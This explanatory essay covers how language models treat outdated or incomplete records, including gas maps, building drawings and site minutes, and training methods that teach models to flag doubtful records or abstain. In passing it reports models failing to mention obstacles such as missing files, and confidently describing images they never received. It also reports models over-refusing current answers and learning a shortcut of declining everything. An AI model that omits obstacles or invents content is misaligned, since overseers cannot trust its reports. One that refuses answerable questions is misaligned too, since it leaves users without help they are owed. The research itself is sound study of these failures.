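Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

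The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, and it declined or partly answered the other 9%, so its guess rate was about 12/21, or 57%. If it learned the answers to a third of that 9%, it would be more useful and no more often wrong, but its guess rate would rise to 12/18, or 67%. A low guess rate also doesn't prove knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8%.

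The same effect complicates comparing two settings of one model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The rise may be another case of reasoning encouraging guesses, but some of it could come from the model answering more questions correctly, which shrinks the denominator.

For the contractor's main, the guess rate is still more informative than accuracy, because a model's training data never includes the pipe's position. But the guess rate doesn't predict how often the model would invent a position. A question about one pipe in one street is obviously about private information, so a model may decline it more readily than an obscure question about law.

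The differences between developers suggest that they can largely control how often their models guess. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guess rate of 88% at the time, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. The firm has since replaced some of the questions, so the old and new rates aren't directly comparable, but this change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 11% or less.

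Scoring has also changed a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding wrong guesses 5%. This gives models some of the credit for admitting ignorance that Kalai and colleagues found missing from most popular tests.

### Files that never arrive

Sometimes the user believes the model has a record that it never received. This is likely with a scanned drawing, which looks normal on a screen. If the file contains only an image, a program that extracts text from it returns an empty page. The model then receives a question about "the attached drawing", perhaps with a file name, but no drawing.

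In 2025, OpenAI tested how its models handle missing information by removing the images from prompts that asked about them. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures come second-hand from Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay that credits Claude as its writer. The questions were entirely about the missing images, so this should be about the easiest kind of gap to notice.

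*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two models, reports that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

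Suppose a building manager asks an assistant to list every shut-off valve shown on 12 drawings, and one drawing fails to open. The assistant lists the valves on the other 11 without mentioning the failure. A grader who checked each entry against its drawing might find no errors, but a plumber could waste time in a flood looking for a valve that isn't on the list. A tester can check for this problem by removing one drawing from a set and seeing whether the assistant reports that it is missing.

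The software that opens the drawings can also catch the failure without relying on the model. It received 12 files and got text or an image from only 11, so it can print the name of the file that failed above the list.

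## Telling the model when a record applies and how it was checked

The software that opens an owner's drawings can attach facts to each one before the model reads it, such as its date, the survey method, or a note that a later drawing replaced it. Somebody has to collect those facts, so it helps to know which ones change the model's answers. The date is the easiest to get because most files already have one, but a date alone changes the answers very little.

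### One document, two dates

Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their reversals for which an official source showed when the old advice stopped applying. For each one, they gave a model the old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, using one date when the advice still applied and one after it was withdrawn. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one. The correct choice was the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later date. In some runs, the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

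They scored each model by its applicability gap:

G = (share of old answers while the advice holds) − (share of old answers after its withdrawal)

A model that always switches scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
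| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made 6 of the 50 switches and Llama-3.1-70B made 7. With an end date in the prompt, Qwen made all 50 in either format, while Llama made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

In the dates-only version, a model can switch only if it knows from its training that the advice changed, and roughly when. Once the prompt contains the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The experiment therefore shows that large models act on an end date they are given, but doesn't show that they can work one out. Dates alone should help even less with the gas main, since no model learned in training when the kerb moved. The small models often failed even to compare the dates, so a developer using one could have ordinary software do it and leave expired documents out of the prompt.

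Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the two large models by copying the internal state at the question's date from the prompt where the advice still held into the prompt where it no longer did. This restored almost all of the preference for the old answer, and in Llama it multiplied the odds of the old answer against the current one by about 2,500. Copying the state around the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. The parts of the model that carried the effect also helped it compare ordinary dates and numbers, so it probably has no special mechanism for stale documents. The test used only 20 questions per model, all of which the model already handled correctly, so the results explain the models' successes better than their failures.

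### Ranking documents by date

A search system can use dates before the model reads anything, by moving newer documents up the results. Ahmed and colleagues tested a fixed rule:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Similarity is the usual measure of how closely a document matches the question in meaning. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the store to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another.

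With correct dates, the rule lowered poisoning rates by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for two models on legal and medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on legal questions fell from 64% to 54%. Even with the rule, the rates stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. Without dates, the results ranged from four points better to about one point worse, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the rule never picked the current document, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

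The formula explains why wrong dates do so much damage. Suppose the store holds only the 1987 gas map and the 2009 drawing from the water works. The drawing starts 0.5 ahead because it is newer, so the map ranks first only if its similarity score is more than 1 higher, which will almost never happen. This is true even if somebody sketched the gas main on the drawing carelessly. Favouring the newest document makes sense for medical advice, because new guidance usually replaces old guidance on the same subject, but a 2009 drawing doesn't replace a 1987 map unless somebody looked at the gas main again.

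### Nobody writes down the day a drawing goes wrong

Medical advice can have an end date because a committee withdraws it on a particular day. A gas map can become misleading without the gas company knowing, for example when the council's contractor moves a kerb, so the company has no end date to record.

A work order may show when staff replaced a pump, and a permit may show when a builder removed a wall. Owners should add these dates to the old records as end dates wherever they can find them, because end dates improved the large models' answers more than anything else in these tests. The date on a revised drawing is less reliable because it shows when the designers changed their plan. The building itself may have changed months earlier or later, or not at all.

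Most records will have no end date. An owner can still tell the model how somebody established a fact, which later decisions affect it, and how quickly facts of that kind usually change.

### How somebody found the pipe

The American Society of Civil Engineers' standard ASCE 38-22 defines four quality levels for the location information in design plans, from D (the weakest) to A.

| Level | What somebody has done | For the gas main |
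|---|---|---|
| D | Collected maps, permits and people's recollections | Found the 1987 map |
| C | Surveyed visible features and matched the records to them | Checked the mapped line against valve covers in the road |
| B | Traced the line from the surface with instruments | Followed the main with a detector and surveyed its route |
| A | Exposed the line and measured it | Dug a trial hole |

*ASCE 38-22 SUE Standard Updates* (Kaisershot, 2023), a consultant's slide deck for a Texas utilities conference, gives a tolerance of 60 millimetres for level B and a vertical tolerance of 30 millimetres for level A. It gives none for levels C or D.

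The levels are useful when flagging a record because each one suggests the next check. An assistant that sees a gas main at level D can tell the contractor to look for valve covers, then have a crew trace the line, and then dig a trial hole where the trench comes close to the main.

Each stretch of pipe should have its own level, because one survey can produce several levels. Slides from OSPE, an engineering society, show a line that a crew traced at level B except for one stretch where the instruments picked up no signal. That stretch stays at level D. According to the slides, a patch in the road surface can't by itself raise a line to level C, because it shows only that somebody once dug there.

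Everyday paperwork is often less detailed. According to *Updated ASCE 38-22 utility engineering standard* (Dahlquist, 2023), Minnesota's highway department requires a note on every plan giving a single quality level for all its underground utility information, even if the project doesn't affect any utilities. A federal highway office's form, *Utility Data Quality Level* (Central Federal Lands Highway Division, 2026), likewise records one letter per project. A system that copied that letter to every pipe would overrate the stretch where the crew found no signal.

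Plans may also omit the levels. National Academies' *Developing a Guide to Depicting Utility Facilities in Design Plans* (2026) warns that highway plans sometimes show lines from design records and lines from a survey as if they were equally accurate, and that engineers then base major decisions on them. In one of its examples, the One Call and surveyed positions of a line in a field are 7 feet (2.1 metres) apart. If both kinds of line look the same in the finished drawing, neither a model nor a designer can tell which is which. Designers who are unsure generally ask the utility to move its line, which is expensive.

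A good survey report also lists what the crew did not check. Kaisershot includes areas the crew could not investigate and utilities outside the job. This makes blank parts of a map much easier to interpret, because a blank is some evidence that nothing is there if the crew searched the area, but no evidence if a parked lorry kept them out.

However, a record keeps its quality level even after it goes out of date. If a crew traced a main in 2009 and somebody moved it in 2015, the old trace is still marked level B. The record therefore needs to give the survey date and what the surveyor measured from, as well as the level. A distance measured from the kerb becomes wrong if the council moves the kerb, while a position in map coordinates stays correct. National Academies notes that utility owners' drawings typically lack a proper reference to a coordinate system.

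An owner could grade plant room records in a similar way. The lowest grade would go to values copied from the design, the next to values from the contractor's handover documents, the third to values somebody confirmed by visiting the room, and the highest to values somebody read off the machine's nameplate. Each attribute would need its own grade, as the Edmonton museum's model showed. This would check some of the same things as the "traceable, verifiable, and complete" test for gas pipelines, but with steps between pass and fail.

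None of these engineering sources tests whether a language model trusts a level B line more than a level D line. Since the large models did best when the prompt spelled out the end date, it is probably safer to write "from records only, never checked on site" than "QLD".

### Decisions that replace earlier decisions

The minutes of site meetings are a running record of changes to a building project. *Chronological Knowledge Retrieval* (Kostis, Sanchiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to search the minutes of a finished project in Belgium. The 60 documents are in French, average about nine pages, and date from January 2022 to June 2024.

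One item concerns sprinkler pipes. In November 2023 somebody at the meeting asked whether the pipes were too far from the ceiling. By late January 2024 the builder had added 20 centimetres of insulation, which buried four sprinkler heads. The new proposal was to turn all four heads around and move two of them by a metre. The later minutes left out much of the earlier discussion to save space. An ordinary search for the sprinklers could return the November question, the January proposal or both.

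The system takes the meeting date from each document's first page and attaches it to every passage in that document. It then divides the documents into consecutive periods, searches each period separately, and has a language model write one answer per period. The user sees a timeline of answers next to the pages they came from. Kostis and colleagues chose this design partly because favouring recent passages could push out more relevant ones, which is also a weakness of the ranking rule above.

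They tried different period lengths on eight questions from the company's experts, such as which colour the project chose for the window frames. Here precision and recall are based on relevant pages within each period, not correct flags.

| Documents per period | Number of periods | Precision | Recall | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 34% | 92% | 275 |
| 6 | 10 | 73% | 57% | 55 |
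| 10 | 6 | 71% | 43% | 28 |
| 60 | 1 | 80% | 18% | 6 |

Searching by period clearly found more, but partly because it gave the model more passages. Each search gave the model five, so searching six periods gave it up to 30. A single search that returned 30 might have done nearly as well, but the researchers don't report trying one.

With ten documents per period and the chosen settings, the top five results included at least one relevant page 93% of the time, but they included only 45% of the relevant pages. If the latest decision is on one of the missing pages, the timeline ends with a decision that no longer stands. The system can also lose a change when it shortens the timeline. A language model judges whether neighbouring answers agree, and if it judges that they do, the system keeps only the earlier text. If the model misses that a sprinkler head has moved by a metre, the user sees only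 the old position.

The evaluation has two gaps that matter for flagging. Kostis and colleagues scored only periods that contained a relevant page, so the scores don't show how often the system invents a decision for a period that had none. They also didn't score the written answers, because they considered this too subjective. They do give an example in which the system is asked for all the remarks by SECO, one of the firms in the minutes. The answer from a single search lists a few remarks but leaves out SECO's refusal of a brickwork arrangement, which the period-by-period answer includes.

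An end date is the most useful thing an owner can get from such a timeline. Once somebody confirms that the January proposal replaced the November one, the owner can label the older passage "superseded in January 2024". The large models followed this kind of statement almost perfectly in the test by Ahmed and colleagues.

Some changes won't produce such a label. The insulation was a separate decision that affected the sprinklers, and the minutes connect the two only because somebody noticed the buried heads. Minutes also record what people agreed to do, but somebody has to look at the ceiling to find out whether the plumber turned the sprinkler heads.

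### How quickly different facts change

When there is no later decision to find, the type of fact still gives some indication of whether a record is current. A pipe's material rarely changes during its life, while its maintenance contractor may change every few years.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, tested whether language models can tell lasting facts from changeable ones. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions, mostly from real users of a chat assistant. Linguists labelled each question evergreen if its answer stays the same and mutable if it changes. The researchers trained a small classifier on these labels. Its F1 score on the test questions was 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Llama-3.1-70B, the best of 12 general models, and 0.807 for GPT-4.1. Random guessing scored 0.637.

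They also found that a model is only slightly less certain of its words when it answers a question about something changeable. The correlations between uncertainty and changeability ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, so a developer can't rely on the model's uncertainty to identify which facts go out of date. The classifier erred towards caution, labelling stable facts as changeable about twice as often as it labelled changeable facts as stable. Some questions were impossible to classify from their wording. For example, the number of books an author has written is fixed only if the author is dead.

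Almost everything in a building can change eventually, so a yes-or-no label for whether a record can change would not separate one record from another. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses 12 classes for how soon an answer changes, from "within an hour" to "never". On its 4,031 questions, the best model tested, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, chose the right class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. Another language model produced the answer key by labelling each question 13 times. People who checked 240 of the questions agreed with 76% of its labels, so some of Gemma's errors may be errors in the key.

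How often a fact changes can depend on circumstances. An Olympic medal table changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma such questions with two descriptions of the situation, each calling for a different class. Gemma was right for about 47% of one set of descriptions and 45% of the other, but it was right for both descriptions of the same question only 14.8% of the time. If its successes on the two sets had been independent, it would have been right for both about 21% of the time, so it seems to have often given the same answer regardless of the description.

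Buildings also change in bursts. A kerb can stay in place for 50 years and then move because the council rebuilds the junction. A plant room may lose half its equipment in one refurbishment. An owner's records of past replacements and planned works are probably a better guide to these rates of change than a model's general estimate of how long pumps last.

### The chance that an old entry still holds

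If an owner knows roughly how often a type of equipment gets replaced, a simple formula turns the age of an entry into a probability:

P(still true) = exp(−age / mean life)

Suppose an entry for a pump is 10 years old, and the owner replaces such pumps every 15 years on average. Then P = exp(−10/15) ≈ 0.51, so the entry is about as likely to be wrong as right. For a 2-year-old entry, P ≈ 0.88.

The formula assumes the entry was correct to begin with. If only 90% of new entries are correct, the 10-year-old one has a 0.9 × 0.51 ≈ 46% chance of still being correct.

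It also assumes that nobody updates the entry after a replacement. Suppose staff record 80% of replacements. An entry that has stood unchanged for 10 years is then stale only if they missed a replacement in that time. Missed replacements happen once every 15 / 0.2 = 75 years on average, so the probability that the entry is still correct rises to exp(−10/75) ≈ 0.88. How reliably an owner records replacements can therefore matter more than how long the pump lasts.

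The least realistic assumption is that a new pump is as likely to be replaced next year as an old one, since real machines wear out. Suppose instead that every pump lasts between 10 and 20 years, with all lifetimes in that range equally likely, so the mean is still 15 years. An entry made when the pump was new is then certain to be true after 10 years, whereas the formula gives 51%. But if a surveyor listed the pumps in a building where staff had been replacing them steadily for decades, many would already have been old, and only a third of the entries would still be true 10 years later. The installation date is therefore worth recording separately from the date of the entry.

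Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tested a more flexible version of this calculation. They trained a model to predict how long a fact lasts, then multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact lasts longer than the time since the system was trained. Like the simple formula, their method doesn't account for when the fact began.

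Two systems trained on answers from 2018 were tested on 322 questions with answers from 2021, by which time 157 of the answers had changed. Lowering confidence according to how long each fact was predicted to stay true reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27 to 13 percentage points for one system and from 43 to 24 for the other. Lowering confidence by the same amount for every answer would have reduced the gaps to 18 and 26 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and the rest came from predicting which facts change quickly. For the second system, the predicted lifetimes reduced the gap by only 2 more points.

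A model that doubts everything also withholds answers that are still current. When Zhang and Choi put the same questions to GPT-4, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

For the gas main, the prompt should include any specific evidence that the kerb has moved, instead of the general rate at which kerbs move. If the search finds a 2014 council drawing that shows the kerb being moved, the text attached to the map could read, "Surveyed in 1987 as a distance from the kerb. From records only, never checked on site. Depth and service pipes not recorded. A council drawing shows that the kerb moved in 2014." If the survey date is unknown, the entry should read "date unknown", because wrong dates did more harm than missing ones in the ranking test.

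## Training a model to flag doubtful records

A language model can still reply only "1.5 metres" even when the kerb's history and the missing depth are noted beside the map. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, small models often ignored even an explicit end date. Training changes the model's parameters so that it habitually flags such records. The developer builds examples and decides on the right reply to each. The developer then trains the model to imitate those replies, trains it to prefer them to worse ones, and finally rewards it based on the results of its own attempts.

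No published study appears to have trained a language model on construction records paired with site surveys. The evidence for each step comes from questions about general knowledge, mathematics and similar subjects, so it shows how the training methods work but not how well a trained assistant would do on gas maps.

### Building matched sets

In a matched set, the question stays the same and only the records change, so the model has to use the records to choose the right reply. In one set, the contractor asks, "My trench runs 2.5 metres from the kerb. Where is the gas main?"

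| Version | Records in the prompt | Target reply |
|---|---|---|
| Current | A map redrawn in 2024 after a crew traced the main | The main is 2.5 metres from the kerb, directly under your trench. A crew traced it in 2024. |
| Old but correct | The 1987 map, and a report that a crew exposed the main last month where the map shows it | The main is 1.5 metres from the kerb, one metre from your trench. A trial hole confirmed this last month. |
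| Superseded | The 1987 map, and a 2014 council drawing that moves the kerb back by a metre | The 1987 map gives 1.5 metres, but the kerb has since moved back a metre. The main is probably under your trench, so dig a trial hole by hand first. |
| Truncated | The 1987 map with the printed distance cut off | The map shows a main on your side of the street, but this copy has lost the distance. Ask the gas company for the full sheet. |
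| Conflicting | The 1987 map, and the 2009 water works drawing | The gas map puts the main 1.5 metres from your kerb, and the water works drawing puts it across the street. Have a crew trace it before you dig. |
| Harmless extra | The 1987 map, last month's report, and a 2014 council drawing that only adds street lamps | The main is 1.5 metres from the kerb, one metre from your trench. A trial hole confirmed this last month. |

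The training data includes the old but correct version because otherwise every 1987 map in it would come with a flag, and the model would learn to flag anything from 1987. The street lamp example likewise keeps the model from learning to flag every council drawing. The first reply warns the contractor about a pipe under the trench, but this isn't a flag, because nothing casts doubt on the record. Every reply can include general advice to dig by hand near gas pipes.

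Software can produce thousands of these sets by changing the streets, distances and dates. All six versions of a street should go into either the training data or the test data, because a model trained on some of them can do well when tested on the others partly by remembering the street.

### Labels from the site

The set leaves out what is probably the most common case, a prompt that contains only the 1987 map. The right reply then depends on how often such maps turn out to be wrong, which the documents don't show. Measuring this requires labels from site checks, such as trial holes, pipe replacements and repairs after a strike. The Flint team used such labels for a statistical model. A language model would also need the documents exactly as they stood before the check, because if the file already contains the corrected map, the model only learns to read the correction.

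The last stage of training need not use an enormous number of examples. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 656 questions. At the pace of Kim and colleagues in Edmonton, 656 pieces of equipment would take about 1,600 hours, plus the time to check them on site. But one pump can supply questions about several attributes, so the work could take much less time.

A developer who turns site labels directly into target replies can give the model contradictory targets for the same input. Suppose the index cards for 100 Flint homes all read "Copper" and look alike in every other way, but crews find lead at 24 of the homes. The developer writes a flagged reply for those 24 and a plain reply for the other 76. The best the model can learn from these examples is to flag such cards at random 24% of the time, which would catch about six of the 24 wrong cards. If the system always picks the likelier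 reply, it will flag none.

It is therefore better to write target replies only where the documents justify them, as in the matched set, and to save the site results for the stages that use rewards.

### Imitating good replies

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt and a target reply, then adjusts its parameters to make each word of that reply more likely. If every target is a confident answer, the model learns to answer confidently even when it has no basis for the answer.

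In *R-Tuning*, an early remedy, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer all the training questions and compared its answers with the key. After the correct answer to each question, they added "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong, then fine-tuned the model on the result. They tested the method on three collections of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented concepts. A 7-billion-parameter model refused 2–17% of them before this training and 95–99% after it. Because the collections contained no answerable questions, a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

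R-Tuning's original format suits physical records quite well because it keeps the answer and attaches the doubt to it, as a flag does. Later versions mostly replace the answer with "I don't know". R-Tuning's labels suit records less well because they mark what the model failed to remember, whereas the contractor's assistant reads the main's position from a map. A developer would have to sort the examples by whether the documents support an unqualified answer.

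Some methods try to work without an answer key. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure, which generally worked at least as well as using a key. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, and *CalibraRL* (2026) uses a similar measure for answers drawn from supplied documents. These signals can reveal a shaky memory or an unclear passage, but not a clear record that is out of date. If a kerb has moved since a map was printed, a model that copies "1.5 metres" from the map will still do so with high probability every time.

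Training a model by imitation may also fail to teach it when not to answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about who held a position or was married to whom at a given time. Each question came with a long document, and some had no answer. When asked who the actress Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but she had divorced in 1965 and did not marry Fabre until later. Such a question is similar to asking whether a record was valid on a given day. After supervised fine-tuning, the small models refused fewer answerable questions, but they also refused fewer unanswerable ones, so they had mostly become more willing to answer.

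The researchers still needed a supervised stage, for which they had OpenAI's o1 write out its reasoning for the training questions. They kept the examples that ended in the right answer, 2,119 for the easier questions and 1,045 for the harder ones. Training failed when they went straight to rewards. Training a model to flag doubtful records would probably fail without a supervised stage too, because a reward can only strengthen a kind of reply that the model already writes sometimes.

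### Choosing between two replies

Imitation training shows the model a good reply but no bad one. In preference training, each prompt comes with a preferred reply and a rejected one. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to favor the preferred reply over the rejected one more strongly than a copy of the model from before this stage does.

For the superseded map, the preferred reply mentions the kerb, and the rejected one gives only "1.5 metres". For the old map with last month's trial hole, the preferred reply gives the answer without a caveat, and the rejected one adds, "but this map dates from 1987 and may be out of date." Pairs like the second directly train the model against over-flagging.

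In *KnowPO*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used preference pairs to teach models when to answer from retrieved documents and when to answer from memory. Each prompt had four documents. In one type of prompt, one document contained an answer that differed from the model's own, and the model was supposed to adopt it. In the other type, none of the four answered the question, and the model was supposed to fall back on its memory. The rejected replies showed two mistakes: ignoring a useful document and taking a plausible-looking name from a useless one.

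On the main test, the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan2 adopted the document's answer 44% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. When the documents were useless, it kept its own answer 10% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. The best rival method reached 59% on the first measure and 21% on the second.

The goal is wrong for doubtful records, though. Some of the documents contained false answers that GPT-4 had made up, and the training rewarded the model for adopting those too. An assistant trained this way would be more likely than before to repeat the 1987 distance. The researchers' method of building the pairs is still useful. They tried ratios of the two opposite kinds of pair from 1:5 to 5:1 and settled on equal numbers, because a surplus of either kind improved one skill but weakened the other. This suggests starting with roughly equal numbers of pairs that penalize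 a missing flag and pairs that penalize a needless one.

### Rewarding the result

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the chance of being right is p, then answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p − k(1 − p)

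This is more than the zero for abstaining when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with k = 4 it is 0.8. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average if k = 1, so the model should give it. If k = 4, it scores 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the model should abstain. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

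For physical records, a flagged answer can replace abstention and earn 0, and p becomes the chance that the record matches the asset. These rewards also solve the problem with the 100 Flint cards. A plain "copper" would be right at about three-quarters of those homes. With k = 1 the model earns most by always giving the plain answer, and with k = 4 it earns most by flagging every card, so it gains nothing by flagging at random in either case.

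Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt, so that the model can adjust its caution to match. (They pair a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a penalty applied only in training fixes one threshold. An owner who later wanted a more cautious assistant would therefore have to train another.

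#### What the penalty did in practice

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the version with k = 1. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and training compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, and the grader gives −1 to both, neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention gets 0 instead, it beats the average and becomes more likely.

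The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning with "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Rewards: +1 for right, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL: +1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

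The model trained with TruthRL gave less than half as many wrong answers as the untrained model and also got more questions right. Compared with training that treated abstention more harshly, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by about 4 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

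The researchers also varied what abstaining earned. If it earns a points and a wrong answer costs 1, the threshold becomes (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model moved in the direction the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward, but their main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which uses the same weights as that reward. If a wrong answer counts four times as much as a right one, the three rows score −50, −21 and −13, so the most cautious model scores highest. A model that declined everything would score 0, higher than all three. For someone digging near a gas pipe, a wrong position presumably does far more than four times as much harm as a right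 one does good, so a developer shouldn't copy k = 1 just because it did best on a general benchmark.

They also tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times before training. This did slightly worse, with 21.9% wrong. They attribute the result to the model's knowledge changing during training while the labels stayed the same. Outdated labels are less of a problem for incomplete records, because a depth missing from the map stays missing however much the model learns.

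#### How many doubtful records to include

Rewarding a model for abstaining can fail badly if the training data has the wrong proportion of unanswerable questions. Zhou, Jin and colleagues gave 1 point for correctly answering "No Answer", up to 2 for a correct answer, and nothing for any mistake. They trained one model on the original data, in which 12.4% of the questions had no answer, and a second on data in which half had no answer. They tested both on 2,866 questions.

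| Unanswerable in training | Caught, out of 322 | Wrongly declined, out of 2,544 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 123 | 228 |
| 50% | 322 | 2,544 |

The second model had learned to say "No Answer" to everything. The researchers call this a shortcut, since abstaining is much easier to learn than working out who was married to whom. Their reward scheme also encourages it. Half the questions are unanswerable, so always abstaining earns an average of 0.5 points per question. Always answering earns 2 points for each correct answer. Ignoring partial credit for near misses, it scores higher only if the model gets more than half of the answerable questions right, which a small model early in training probably doesn't.

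An equal split isn't always harmful. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model to abstain and then clarify its refusal, uses roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its supervised stage. Before reinforcement learning, a developer can calculate the reward a model would earn by flagging everything. If that is more than the current model earns, the developer needs to change the reward or the mix of questions first.

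With the original mix, rewards did improve the answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o. It also caught more of the unanswerable questions in the easier set than a model trained only by imitation, but it caught fewer in the harder set, which accuracy alone would not show.

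#### Questions whose answers have changed

Pan and colleagues compared several training methods on FreshQA, the part of AbstentionBench that covers outdated information. Their method, TIAR, starts from the TruthRL reward and adjusts it to the difficulty of each question. The model tries each question eight times, and p̂ is the share of right answers among the attempts that didn't abstain. Training adds 1 − 2p̂ to the credit for abstaining. If one attempt is right, five are wrong and two abstain, p̂ is 1/6 and the credit for each abstention rises by about 0.67. If every answer the model gives is right, the credit for each abstention falls by 1.

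Each cell shows how often the model abstained when it should have, how often its abstentions were warranted, and how often it was correct on questions that had an answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 66.1 / 74.1 / 40.0 | 84.2 / 78.4 / 89.0 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 70.1 / 74.3 / 48.0 | 81.4 / 77.8 / 84.0 |
| TruthRL | 75.7 / 73.6 / 54.0 | 82.5 / 79.8 / 90.0 |
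| TIAR | 75.1 / 73.9 / 55.0 | 81.4 / 79.6 / 88.0 |

For Llama, both reward methods clearly beat R-Tuning. For Qwen, all four methods are within a few points of each other, and R-Tuning caught the most. TIAR and TruthRL are nearly tied on both models, and TIAR had the better abstention score on 17 of the benchmark's 31 sets. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't include the untrained models, so it can't show how much any of the methods helped.

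These questions test whether a model doubts its own memory of facts that may have changed. They don't include outdated documents, and the researchers leave retrieval to future work. A model that does well on them might still accept an outdated document, such as the 1987 map, without question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward with three outcomes teaches the model which side of a threshold a record falls on, but not by how much. The alternative is to have the model output a probability that its answer is right, and to score that probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A probability of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the answer is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong.

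Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this from the usual point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the score otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose 80% of maps like the contractor's are correct. A model that says 80% scores 0.64 on average, and one that says 100% scores 0.60.

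The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it is unsuitable because its penalty has no limit. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would therefore score higher by deliberately giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

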